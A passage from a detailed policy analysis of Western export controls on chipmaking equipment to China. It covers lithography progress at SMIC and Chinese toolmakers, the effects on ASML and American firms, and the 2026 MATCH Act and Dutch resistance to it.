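| First 7nm chips | 2022 (SMIC) | 2018 (TSMC) | Four years |
| First 5nm chips | None by late 2026 | 2020 (TSMC) | At least six years |
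| Transistors per square millimetre | 113 million (SMIC's N+3) | 224 million (TSMC's N3P) | Half as dense |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million (Huawei) | 5.9 million (Nvidia) | A quarter as many |
| AI computing power, 2026, in H100s | 880,000 (Huawei) | 23 million (Nvidia) | Less than 4% as much |

The goal is met if the gap is counted in nodes, but it was already met in March 2021, when SMIC was making 14nm chips and TSMC was making 5nm chips, three generations ahead. Both companies have since advanced two generations, so the gap is the same. From node names alone, a reader could conclude either that the controls achieved nothing or that they stopped China from catching up.

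SMIC was catching up through the 7nm generation. It was selling 14nm chips by early 2020, about six years after the 16nm generation first appeared, and it reached 7nm only four years after TSMC. But it has still not reached 5nm, where it is already six years behind. This is roughly what would be expected from the optics, since making 5nm chips without EUV requires halving the pitch twice on more layers. The delay at 5nm is the best evidence that controls on lithography have held China back. Most of this effect came from the Dutch refusal to allow EUV exports, which predated the commission's proposal.

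China is furthest behind in the volume of chips it makes, which is the gap that matters most for training AI systems and the one that changes fastest. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will nearly double in 2026, but Huawei's share of computing power will stay tiny because Nvidia is also growing and Nvidia's chips are improving faster. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027, up from nearly seven times in 2026, so China can have many more AI chips each year and still fall further behind.

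### If the allies had refused immersion machines in 2021

Nobody can check what would have happened if the Netherlands and Japan had adopted the commission's policy straight away, but the figures above suggest some limits on the answer.

An early ban probably would not have completely prevented SMIC from making 7nm chips. It had immersion machines before 2021, and it does not need many. A fab processing 45,000 wafers a month, with its machines running at half their theoretical speed, would need about 15 of them at 34 exposures per wafer, or 45 at 100 exposures. SemiAnalysis thought in early 2023 that SMIC owned more than a hundred deep ultraviolet machines, although that count included dry ones. SMIC could have moved some immersion machines from its 28nm lines to its 7nm lines. This would have reduced its production of ordinary chips, but the Chinese government might well have accepted that.

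SMIC's N+3 process might have come later without the NXT:2000i lithography machine and its successors, which Chinese fabs could buy until late 2023. Quadrupling a pattern leaves less room for misalignment, so it benefits from these machines' better overlay. Nobody outside SMIC knows which models it uses for its finest layers, so this is a guess.

The ban would have hurt new fabs more, because they had no old machines to fall back on. Several of the companies that the Select Committee links to Huawei, such as SwaySure and Pengxinxu, became large customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. Without immersion machines, they could have made few advanced chips. China's memory makers would have had the same problem, because they need immersion machines to make modern DRAM, which high-bandwidth memory is made from. If memory is what limits Huawei now, an early ban might have reduced China's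 output of AI chips more by constraining the memory makers than by constraining SMIC.

The success of a 2021 ban would have depended largely on how quickly it took effect. Chinese fabs bought equipment in the months between the announcement and the start of the allies' 2023 controls. If the three governments had openly negotiated a ban in 2021, starting with the meeting in the commission's draft order, those fabs would have had at least as much warning.

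## Have the controls cost Western toolmakers and sped up China's own?

The commission expected its controls to cost allied companies little and China to have great trouble replacing those companies' machines. Critics predicted that toolmakers would lose their largest market and that Chinese fabs, cut off from foreign machines, would finally have to make Chinese ones work. Toolmakers as a group have not suffered so far. They sold far more to China in 2024 than in 2022, and ASML is having a record year in 2026 with China making up a much smaller share of its sales. The critics have a stronger case on American firms' market share in China and on Chinese machines for etching and deposition.

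### The case that the controls backfire

William Reinsch and two colleagues at CSIS set out the critics' argument in a November 2024 study funded by two American equipment makers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation. Reinsch and his colleagues write that Chinese officials had for decades wanted fabs to buy Chinese machines, but fabs often ignored them because foreign machines were better. In their view, the controls gave fabs a commercial reason to obey. American firms then lose sales and the research money that comes with them, while their competitors gain both. Reinsch and his colleagues call this "design-out" and think it benefits toolmakers in third countries as well as Chinese ones.

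Their evidence on Chinese toolmakers is mostly from 2023, the first full year after the October 2022 rules:

- The share of chipmaking machines in China that came from Chinese makers rose from 21% in 2022 to 40% in 2023.
- Chinese makers won 47% of the equipment tenders that Chinese contract chipmakers held between January and August 2023.
- Sales rose by about 50% at Naura, which makes many kinds of machine, and by 32% at AMEC, which is best known for etching.
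- AMEC had 24% of the market for one type of etching machine in October 2022, and a newspaper report the next year expected its share to reach 60%.

Some companies told CSIS that Chinese officials were making fabs buy most of their machines from an approved list of domestic suppliers, even when this meant producing more defective chips. An investor in Yangtze Memory told the Financial Times that the company buys Chinese equipment if it can, then looks for a supplier outside the United States, and as a last resort develops the machine jointly with a supplier.

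Reinsch and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on third countries is thinner. Several American toolmakers told them that they had quickly lost business to foreign rivals, whose engineers could still work inside advanced Chinese fabs. One person described a Japanese toolmaker that was removing American parts from its machines and advertising the machines as free of American export law. The industry wanted lighter restrictions, but McGuire, who wanted tighter ones, also told Congress that weaker allied rules were shifting market share away from American firms. The two sides disagree mainly about the remedy. McGuire wanted the allies to match the American rules, while Reinsch and colleagues wanted Washington to avoid further unilateral controls and relax some existing ones in exchange for allied cooperation.

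The most independent evidence in the study is an April 2024 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It found that after new controls, affected American companies had 8.6% less revenue, and their share prices fell 2.5% more than the market would explain. American companies also became more likely to drop Chinese customers the controls did not target. Foreign companies selling to the targeted Chinese firms earned more. The paper does not separate toolmakers from other companies, though, and toolmakers' own accounts look much healthier.

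### A policy that dates from 2015

Those accounts are the main evidence in Gregory Allen's study, also for CSIS, which RAND supported and Reinsch reviewed in draft. Allen begins with the dates. In September 2015 the Chinese government published a technical roadmap with targets for replacing foreign equipment:

| Goal in the 2015 roadmap | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Chinese makers supply half of the equipment for 90nm to 32nm chips | Before 2020 |
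| Chinese makers supply half of the lithography machines for 90nm chips | Before 2020 |
| Chinese makers supply 30% of the equipment for 20nm to 14nm chips | Before 2025 |
| China produces its own immersion lithography machines | Before 2025 |
| China produces its own EUV lithography machines | Before 2030 |

This was seven years before the October 2022 rules and two and a half years before April 2018, when the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from American chips. Allen treats that cutoff as the start of the modern controls. Government money also came before the 2022 rules. A state chip fund invested in AMEC in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021.

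Allen also points to solar cells and electric cars to argue that selling freely to China does not stop Chinese competitors from growing. China came to dominate the production of solar cells, and of the machines that make them, without American export controls to spur it on. Allen does not claim that controls would have prevented this. Foreign toolmakers had also helped China's chip industry. Until October 2022 they could legally help Chinese fabs install and repair machines for advanced chips, and some did contract research for those fabs.

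The dates show that the controls did not create China's policy, but the controls could still have affected what fabs bought, because a government target for 2025 does not guarantee orders. Allen's best example of a change in behaviour partly supports the critics. In 2019 Yangtze Memory had more than 800 of its own and its suppliers' staff working to remove American technology from its production. No significant American controls applied to the company at the time, but it was reacting to what had happened to ZTE and expected to be next.

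Allen accepts that the controls made Chinese officials and companies want domestic machines more, but argues that building them takes more than motivation. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers was growing very fast before the controls, and its growth has slowed somewhat since 2021. Allen suggests two possible reasons. The early controls frightened China without cutting off foreign help, while those of 2022 and 2023 also stopped American parts and experts from reaching Chinese toolmakers. Alternatively, Chinese fabs may have bought so many foreign machines, in case of future bans, that they had less need of Chinese ones. Allen does not choose between these explanations. The spending figures also omit two important lithography developers, SMEE and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which do not publish such data.

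### Do Chinese fabs buy 40% of their machines at home, or 10%?

The two CSIS studies differ widely on the Chinese industry's size. Reinsch and colleagues put the Chinese-made share of machines at 40% in 2023. Allen estimates that Chinese makers supplied only 9.6%, by value, of the equipment that customers in China bought that year, and cites a 15% figure from the research firm Bernstein.

One figure counts machines and the other counts money, which could explain part of the difference. If a fab buys 40 Chinese machines at $2 million each and 60 foreign ones at $12 million each, Chinese makers supply 40% of the machines but receive only $80 million of the $800 million spent, or 10%. That gap requires foreign machines to cost six times as much on average, which seems high even with lithography included, so the two figures probably differ in other ways too. For example, Allen's figure covers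 all customers operating in China, including foreign-owned fabs, which have less reason to buy Chinese machines.

The lower figure is more informative for the commission's purposes, because the most expensive machines tend to be the hardest to replace. Allen adds that almost all the Chinese machines were for making older chips. Chinese toolmakers had 3.2% of the worldwide market.

### Toolmakers' sales during and after the stockpiling

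Western toolmakers' accounts do not suggest that the controls were ruining them. Allen found that revenue from China at Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figures are partly estimated. ASML, Tokyo Electron and Advantest also did better in China than in the rest of the world.

Both CSIS studies attribute some of this to stockpiling, which makes sales in those years a poor guide to long-term sales. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM International told investors that Chinese chipmakers would probably buy less soon, because they were struggling to "digest" the machines they already had. Reinsch and colleagues add that a company's Chinese sales can grow while its share of the Chinese market shrinks. American toolmakers told them this was happening.

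China's share of ASML's revenue fell from a third in 2025 to about 16% in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). If ASML's total sales had grown by half in the meantime, its revenue from China would have fallen by about a quarter. Chinese competition cannot explain the fall, because no Chinese company was yet delivering immersion machines.

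Other customers more than made up for it. ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its profit rose to €5 billion from €2.1 billion a year earlier (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). It expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for the year. The company's managers say they will be unable to meet demand in 2027 and 2028, according to *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu.

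Export controls take little revenue from a toolmaker that already has more orders than it can fill. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors in 2024 that the company modelled its sales on worldwide demand for wafers, wherever the fabs were. The commission had made the same assumption when it argued that new fabs elsewhere would replace Chinese customers. New fabs did replace them, but because of the AI boom, which no toolmaker could have counted on in 2021. Losing the same Chinese orders would hurt toolmakers in a slump.

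Other toolmakers are more exposed to Chinese competition than ASML, because Chinese firms make more credible alternatives to their products than to ASML's. In 2024, state-owned enterprises accounted for most of the Chinese revenue of the five toolmakers that the House Select Committee on the CCP studied. The share of worldwide revenue from these customers more than doubled at each of the five between 2022 and 2024. The Chinese government can direct state-owned customers to buy Chinese tools more easily than it can direct private ones.

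One harm falls on American workers more than on American companies, because the companies now ship more of their equipment from other countries. Allen found that in 2016 the three American firms' equipment sales to China were 1.1 times American exports of such equipment to China, so nearly everything shipped from the United States. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, so roughly two thirds shipped from elsewhere. Allen's industry sources said that much of the change began as a legal way around controls that covered only goods exported from the United States. The controls were probably not the only reason. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* notes that KLA had been expanding abroad since 2005, and that Applied Materials does roughly half of its production in Singapore.

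### Chinese immersion machines reach the testing stage

In July 2026 a person familiar with the work told Reuters that China had begun mass-producing its own immersion lithography machines, as The Straits Times reported. The maker is Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in August 2023. It has absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, a start-up affiliated with a Huawei-backed toolmaker. The news outlet The Information had reported plans for about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT among the buyers.

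Five machines are too few to call "mass-producing", and Reuters' source said they needed further testing and were far from matching ASML's. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five and that they were in trials for 28nm production. Such trials test whether a machine can print accurately all day for months. Analysts at JP Morgan wrote that a handful of machines is not the same as tools for high-volume manufacturing, where yield, overlay, speed and reliability matter most.

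China has also announced lithography advances prematurely before. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites Ahn Jin-ho, a lithography specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, who recalled that China "created a buzz" a few years ago over another machine using 193nm light. Ahn has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. In November SMEE said that its newest lithography machines for chip fabs were moving into volume production, with more than 90% of their key components made in China. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports the claim but does not describe the machines as immersion machines.

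Twenty working machines would still be useful, though they would replace less than a quarter of the 90 or so that China bought from ASML in 2024. If they ran at a third of the speed of ASML's, which is roughly the best that Khan expected of SMEE's design, they would do the work of about seven ASML machines. That is too few to supply the country, but they could help keep one advanced production line going if the allies stopped selling and repairing ASML's machines. Their usefulness there would depend on overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up each pattern with the one beneath it, because a machine that passes its trials at 28nm may not be accurate enough for 7nm.

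In October ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese lithography makers had not made significant progress and lacked drive, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). He had investors to reassure, since ASML's shares had dropped 8% in response to The Information's report. But weak demand for Chinese machines would make sense while fabs could still buy ASML's older models.

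### An EUV machine that makes light but no chips

China also has a prototype EUV machine. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) described it, citing people with knowledge of the project. A team that includes former ASML engineers finished the machine in early 2025 in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and generates EUV light, but by December 2025 it had not produced a working chip. Its main weakness is its optics, because the team has struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to those the German firm Zeiss makes for ASML.

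The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, and people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Producing working chips would still be well short of commercial production. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and chips made with its machines first went on sale in 2019. At the same pace China would reach that point in 2043, though it should be quicker, since it has former ASML staff and knows the method works.

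The project also salvages parts from older ASML machines for its engineers to study, and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates work on taking apart and reassembling parts from EUV and deep ultraviolet machines. This weakens the argument that selling machines to China keeps it dependent, because engineers can also use each machine sold as a model for China's own.

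In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production and names power and long-term stability as the main problems. A weak source takes longer to expose each wafer, so a fab could make few chips with it. Jo reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. They suspect such announcements are partly meant to attract state funding and to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

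Forecasts differ partly because people mean different things by success. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) count only large-scale commercial use as success, at 7nm for immersion machines and at 5nm or better for EUV. They start from the time ASML needed for each step. They say ASML's EUV machines could have been called "pre-commercial" for 13 years, from 2006 to 2019. They also quote Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who is more optimistic about China.

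| Source | Immersion machines | EUV machines |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government roadmap, 2015 | Domestic production before 2025 | Domestic production before 2030 |
| People close to the Shenzhen project, 2025 | No forecast | First working chips in 2030 |
| Dylan Patel, March 2026 | Entirely Chinese-made by 2030 | Pre-commercial by 2030 |
| Low and colleagues, June 2026 | Large-scale use in the mid-2030s | Large-scale use in the late 2030s |

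Low and colleagues had only one company's history on which to base their forecast, and China may move faster because it has heavy state support and a known design to follow. The forecast came out a month before the news about Aishengna, but five machines on trial at 28nm are consistent with it.

China missed its own 2015 deadline for immersion machines by more than a year, and it will find it hard to meet its deadline for EUV machines. Even if the controls have sped up Chinese lithography, it is not ahead of the schedule China set before the controls existed.

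### Is there enough time before China has a substitute?

The commission never estimated how long China would need to replace the machines or how much that would cost, although its own conditions for export controls called for such an estimate. By late 2026 there is enough evidence to attempt one, and it varies by type of machine.

The EUV restriction easily meets the condition. The Dutch began withholding the machines in 2019, so even if the Shenzhen project produces its first chips in 2030, the restriction will have held for 11 years, and for nearly two decades if Low and colleagues are right. ASML gave up little because it had plenty of buyers elsewhere. Reinsch and colleagues, who oppose most unilateral equipment controls, call the restriction "a prime example of the power of export controls".

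A ban on immersion machines in 2021 would have come about five years before the first Chinese machines reached fabs, and perhaps 14 years before China could use its own machines to make 7nm chips on a large scale. ASML would have lost a lot of business in the years before AI demand took off. A ban in late 2026 would cost the company less but also delay China by less. It would still probably hold back new Chinese fabs for several years, since nobody has shown that Aishengna's machines can work in volume production. It would also give those fabs a reason to help Aishengna, which they have lacked so far. The partial controls of 2023 and 2024 look worse than a ban at either date. Allen argues that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of a strict policy, including the push towards Chinese substitutes, but few of the benefits.

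Etching and deposition mostly fail. AMEC already had about a quarter of the market for one type of etching machine when the October 2022 rules came out, so in that line China had a substitute before the control began. Firms in Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea sell alternatives too. By August 2026 the contrast with lithography was plain enough for James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, to describe Chinese toolmakers as outselling KLA in etching and deposition while lithography was stuck at five machines a year. (KLA is a weak yardstick, because it mainly makes inspection machines.)

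The exceptions are the most precise tools. ASM International, for example, has more than half the market for machines that deposit material one layer of atoms at a time, and Naura's share was negligible in 2020. Joint controls on these machines could still meet the commission's condition, as could joint controls on inspection and measurement machines, where Chinese makers remain weak. For ordinary etching and deposition machines, a ban mostly shifts sales to AMEC, Naura or Tokyo Electron.

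## Why is allied alignment in dispute again in 2026?

On 2 April 2026 Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days to stop almost all sales of immersion lithography machines to China. If they did not, the United States would apply its own export law to their companies. By 8 December a softened version was in the text of the annual US defence bill, and the Dutch trade minister was due in Washington to argue against it.

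### What the bill would restrict

The U.S. House's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), in its original text, gives the Commerce and State departments 60 days to list the equipment it covers. They would list a machine or component if China does not produce, in high volume, anything comparable to the market leader's product. This is a practical version of the commission's chokepoint test. Some ordinary etching machines might not make the list, given how much of that market Chinese firms already have.

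The test doesn't apply to immersion machines, because the bill covers all of them "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". The bill also names several kinds of etching and deposition machines, including those that make the vertical connections in stacked memory.

The allies would have to block exports of listed equipment to anywhere in China and stop their companies from servicing it there. Existing fabs owned by companies based outside China, such as TSMC's, would be exempt.

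Stricter limits would apply to certain facilities, including advanced Chinese-owned fabs, all Chinese toolmakers, and every facility of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and Yangtze Memory. The allies would have to deny these facilities anything that American law could cover, including any product that contains a chip made with American tools. A Dutch company could not sell SMIC a vacuum pump with such a chip in its controller, even for a fab that makes 28nm chips.

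The bill defines servicing to include installation, repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. Suppose an independent Chinese fab prints 28nm car chips on an NXT:1980i. In late 2026, Dutch officials decide case by case whether it may buy another, and ASML's engineers can maintain the one it has. Under the original bill, officials would refuse the sale and the engineers would have to stop maintaining the existing machine.

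### How the United States would enforce the deadline

American diplomats would start negotiating as soon as the bill became law. After 150 days the two departments would either certify that every allied supplier had adopted the controls or give Congress a list of those that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that was taking "concrete, verifiable steps".

For each country on the list, the US government itself would then have to restrict the equipment. It could claim authority over any machine with American content. BIS could do this for many Dutch and Japanese machines by withdrawing the exemption it gave both countries in 2024. The government could also restrict parts. For example, BIS could let ASML's San Diego subsidiary export light sources only if ASML kept them out of machines for China.

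The US government therefore already has much of the power it would need. The bill would mainly make officials use that power.

An ally that adopted the controls later could get the American ones lifted. But if the ally then "materially weakened" its controls, the United States would have to reimpose its own within 60 days of concluding that this had happened. American officials would have to keep monitoring how the Dutch handled licence applications until the law expired after five years.

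### A softer version, and the defence bill

When the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill in April, Baumgartner offered a milder text, the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). On 22 April the committee advanced the bill, whose cosponsors include 19 Republicans and nine Democrats, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

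| | The commission, 2021 | The bill as introduced | Baumgartner's substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion machines | Emphasised, without naming models | All of them | Covered through the US control list |
| Licence policy | Presumptive denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | No measure | Denial | A licence requirement |
| Existing foreign-owned fabs in China | No exemption | Exempt | Exempt |
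| Time for diplomacy | 180 days to hold a first meeting | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| If an ally refuses | Not addressed | US controls on its exports | US controls on its exports |
| Help with lost sales | Tax credit for new American fabs | A briefing on possible incentives | A report on possible incentives |

The substitute no longer names immersion machines. Instead it refers to an entry on the US control list and drops one of that entry's conditions, apparently the one on overlay. In June, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026) still described the bill as a ban on exporting all immersion machines. The change on servicing may also be smaller than it looks, because officials would have to certify that they review servicing applications under "the same standard" as exports, which probably means presuming denial.

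The longer deadline matters more. After the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached their understanding in January 2023, Japan took about six months to bring its controls into force and the Netherlands took about seven. Both would have met a 240-day deadline but missed a 150-day one, even though the three governments had already finished the main negotiation.

Pete Ricketts, Andy Kim, Jim Risch and Chuck Schumer introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April, and it went to the Banking Committee. The lobbying group FDD Action endorsed the House and Senate bills as one measure with a 150-day deadline, in a document also titled *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Baumgartner's substitute gave the allies 90 days longer.

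By July supporters were trying to attach the bill to the annual defence act, along with two measures on AI chips. Their effort gained support late in the year, after a controversy over China's access to Nvidia's chips. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027.

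The defence bill that House Republicans released on 8 December includes the MATCH Act, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. Chris McGuire, who had worked for the commission and then helped write the 2022 controls, told them that this version was softer than the original. Companies can now sell several critical tools to China, and the Act would still bar the use of American technology in those exports.

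The House and the Senate Armed Services Committee each produced a defence bill earlier in the year, and *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two in October. The December text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House, 2026), seems to be a compromise between the chambers, because it provides for a joint explanatory statement. The House could vote on it within days, but the Senate would also have to pass it.

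### The case for the bill

Supporters of tighter controls point to the difference between American and allied rules. American companies can't sell to or service advanced Chinese fabs, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors often can. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), from Michael Baumgartner's office, says the bill is meant to close "critical gaps". CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* says these gaps give China another source of advanced tools and put American producers at a disadvantage.

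The best argument for covering every immersion machine is that under any overlay limit, Chinese fabs can still buy the best model the limit permits, as they did with the NXT:1980i. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee and cosponsored the bill, wrote a letter in April 2026 about another older immersion model, the NXT:1965Ci.

However, a ban on new sales would come late. CXMT and Yangtze Memory have stockpiled enough of ASML's machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. The American Enterprise Institute's estimate of what China's existing machines could print also suggests that a ban would come late. CNAS and others therefore focus heavily on servicing. IO+ expects yields at Chinese fabs to deteriorate within 12 to 18 months without ASML's engineers, slightly slower than CNAS estimates.

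Nobody has tested those estimates, and Chinese fabs would have time to prepare. If ASML overhauled a fab's machines just before a 240-day deadline, the deterioration might not appear until 20 to 26 months after the bill became law. The fab could also stock up on spare parts and train its own technicians before the deadline.

Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, makes a different argument, that servicing speeds up China's progress on its own immersion machines. Chiu also thinks existing American rules offer a response. Baumgartner's substitute refers to one such rule, General Prohibition 10, which forbids companies to service goods they know were supplied in violation of export law. If BIS can use such rules against servicing, it doesn't need to wait for Congress.

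The bill's limits on components partly address the worry that a ban would help Chinese toolmakers, which may need foreign parts to build their machines. The substitute directs officials to consider light sources, lasers, optics and electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place. Limits on such parts might slow Chinese toolmakers for a while, but would also give China a reason to make the parts itself.

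Some people who want tighter controls emphasize persuasion more. *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) argues that the United States should "rally its partners" to keep China from getting equipment it needs for its military ambitions.

### The Dutch campaign against it

The Dutch government has fought the bill since the spring. By late June its ministers had been to Washington twice, and trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma seemed mainly irritated after the second round of talks, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The subject had also come up during the Dutch king's visit to the United States, according to a news article that members of parliament raised with Sjoerdsma.

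In November the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales "unacceptable" between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), and Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands would not be dictated to. On 2 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the restrictions "extremely unwise" beside President Macron in Paris. At about the same time, the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, warning that the United States could undermine the technological lead it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*). Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress, and Sjoerdsma arranged a last-minute trip to Washington (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions*).

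The main Dutch objection is that export licensing is a national decision. That objection doesn't address whether China should have the machines, but the Dutch also disagree with the policy itself. They want to keep their case-by-case review, which Sjoerdsma says EU law requires.

The bill leaves a way around that legal problem by accepting allied policies with "the same practical effect" as a formal policy of refusal. The Dutch could keep reviewing applications individually and reject them all, as they seem to have done with EUV machines. They would still lose much of their independence, because American officials would check the results.

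ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full servicing ban would cut revenue by 14 to 15% and operating income by 16 to 17%, according to IO+. On 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, the loss would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion, a little under half of what ASML earned in China. China's share has since fallen to about 16%, so losing the same percentage of 2026 revenue would mean losing nearly all of ASML's business there. The estimate may therefore include lost machine sales, since a fab is unlikely to buy a machine that nobody is allowed to maintain. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a figure of up to $9 billion in sales at risk.

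ASML could easily replace some of those sales in 2026, because it has more orders than it can fill. Income from servicing machines in China is harder to replace, because ASML can't move those machines to customers elsewhere if it stops maintaining them.

Critics also complain of a double standard, because the United States wants ASML to give up Chinese sales while Nvidia still sells AI chips to China. The defence bill would partly deal with this complaint. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

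### Brussels, Beijing and Tokyo

The Dutch cabinet also took its campaign to Brussels, according to DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*. IO+ reported that Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them unilaterally. The National Security Commission on AI held a similar view in 2021.

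China denounced the plan to put the measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China could also make it difficult for ASML to obey the bill, because Chinese blocking rules let the government forbid companies to comply with foreign laws that it considers unjustified. If the government used these rules, ASML might break American law by repairing a machine at SMIC and Chinese law by refusing to.

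Japan's government has been much quieter and does not appear to have taken a public position. Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could all lose sales. Tokyo Electron may have the most at stake, because the bill covers much more than lithography, including the etching and deposition machines the company makes.

### A deadline instead of a meeting

The bill is closer to the commission's proposal on immersion machines than any rule the three governments have adopted since 2021. It would apply to all of China, and Baumgartner's substitute uses the commission's presumption of denial. The bill would also impose the limits on servicing that the commission's forecast about repairs depended on.

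Baumgartner's substitute uses a very different method from the commission's, though both allow 240 days. The commission's draft executive order gave that time for a meeting with the allies and a report to the President on whether the Dutch and the Japanese were willing to act. Under the substitute, the United States would start applying its own law to Dutch and Japanese companies if the two countries had not acted by then.

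The bill also has no equivalent of the commission's tax credit, and only asks officials to consider what incentives might help.

Similar pressure worked in 2024, when the Dutch took over the licensing of ASML's older immersion machines from BIS. The Dutch could still approve sales under that arrangement, but they would have to refuse nearly all of them to satisfy the MATCH Act.
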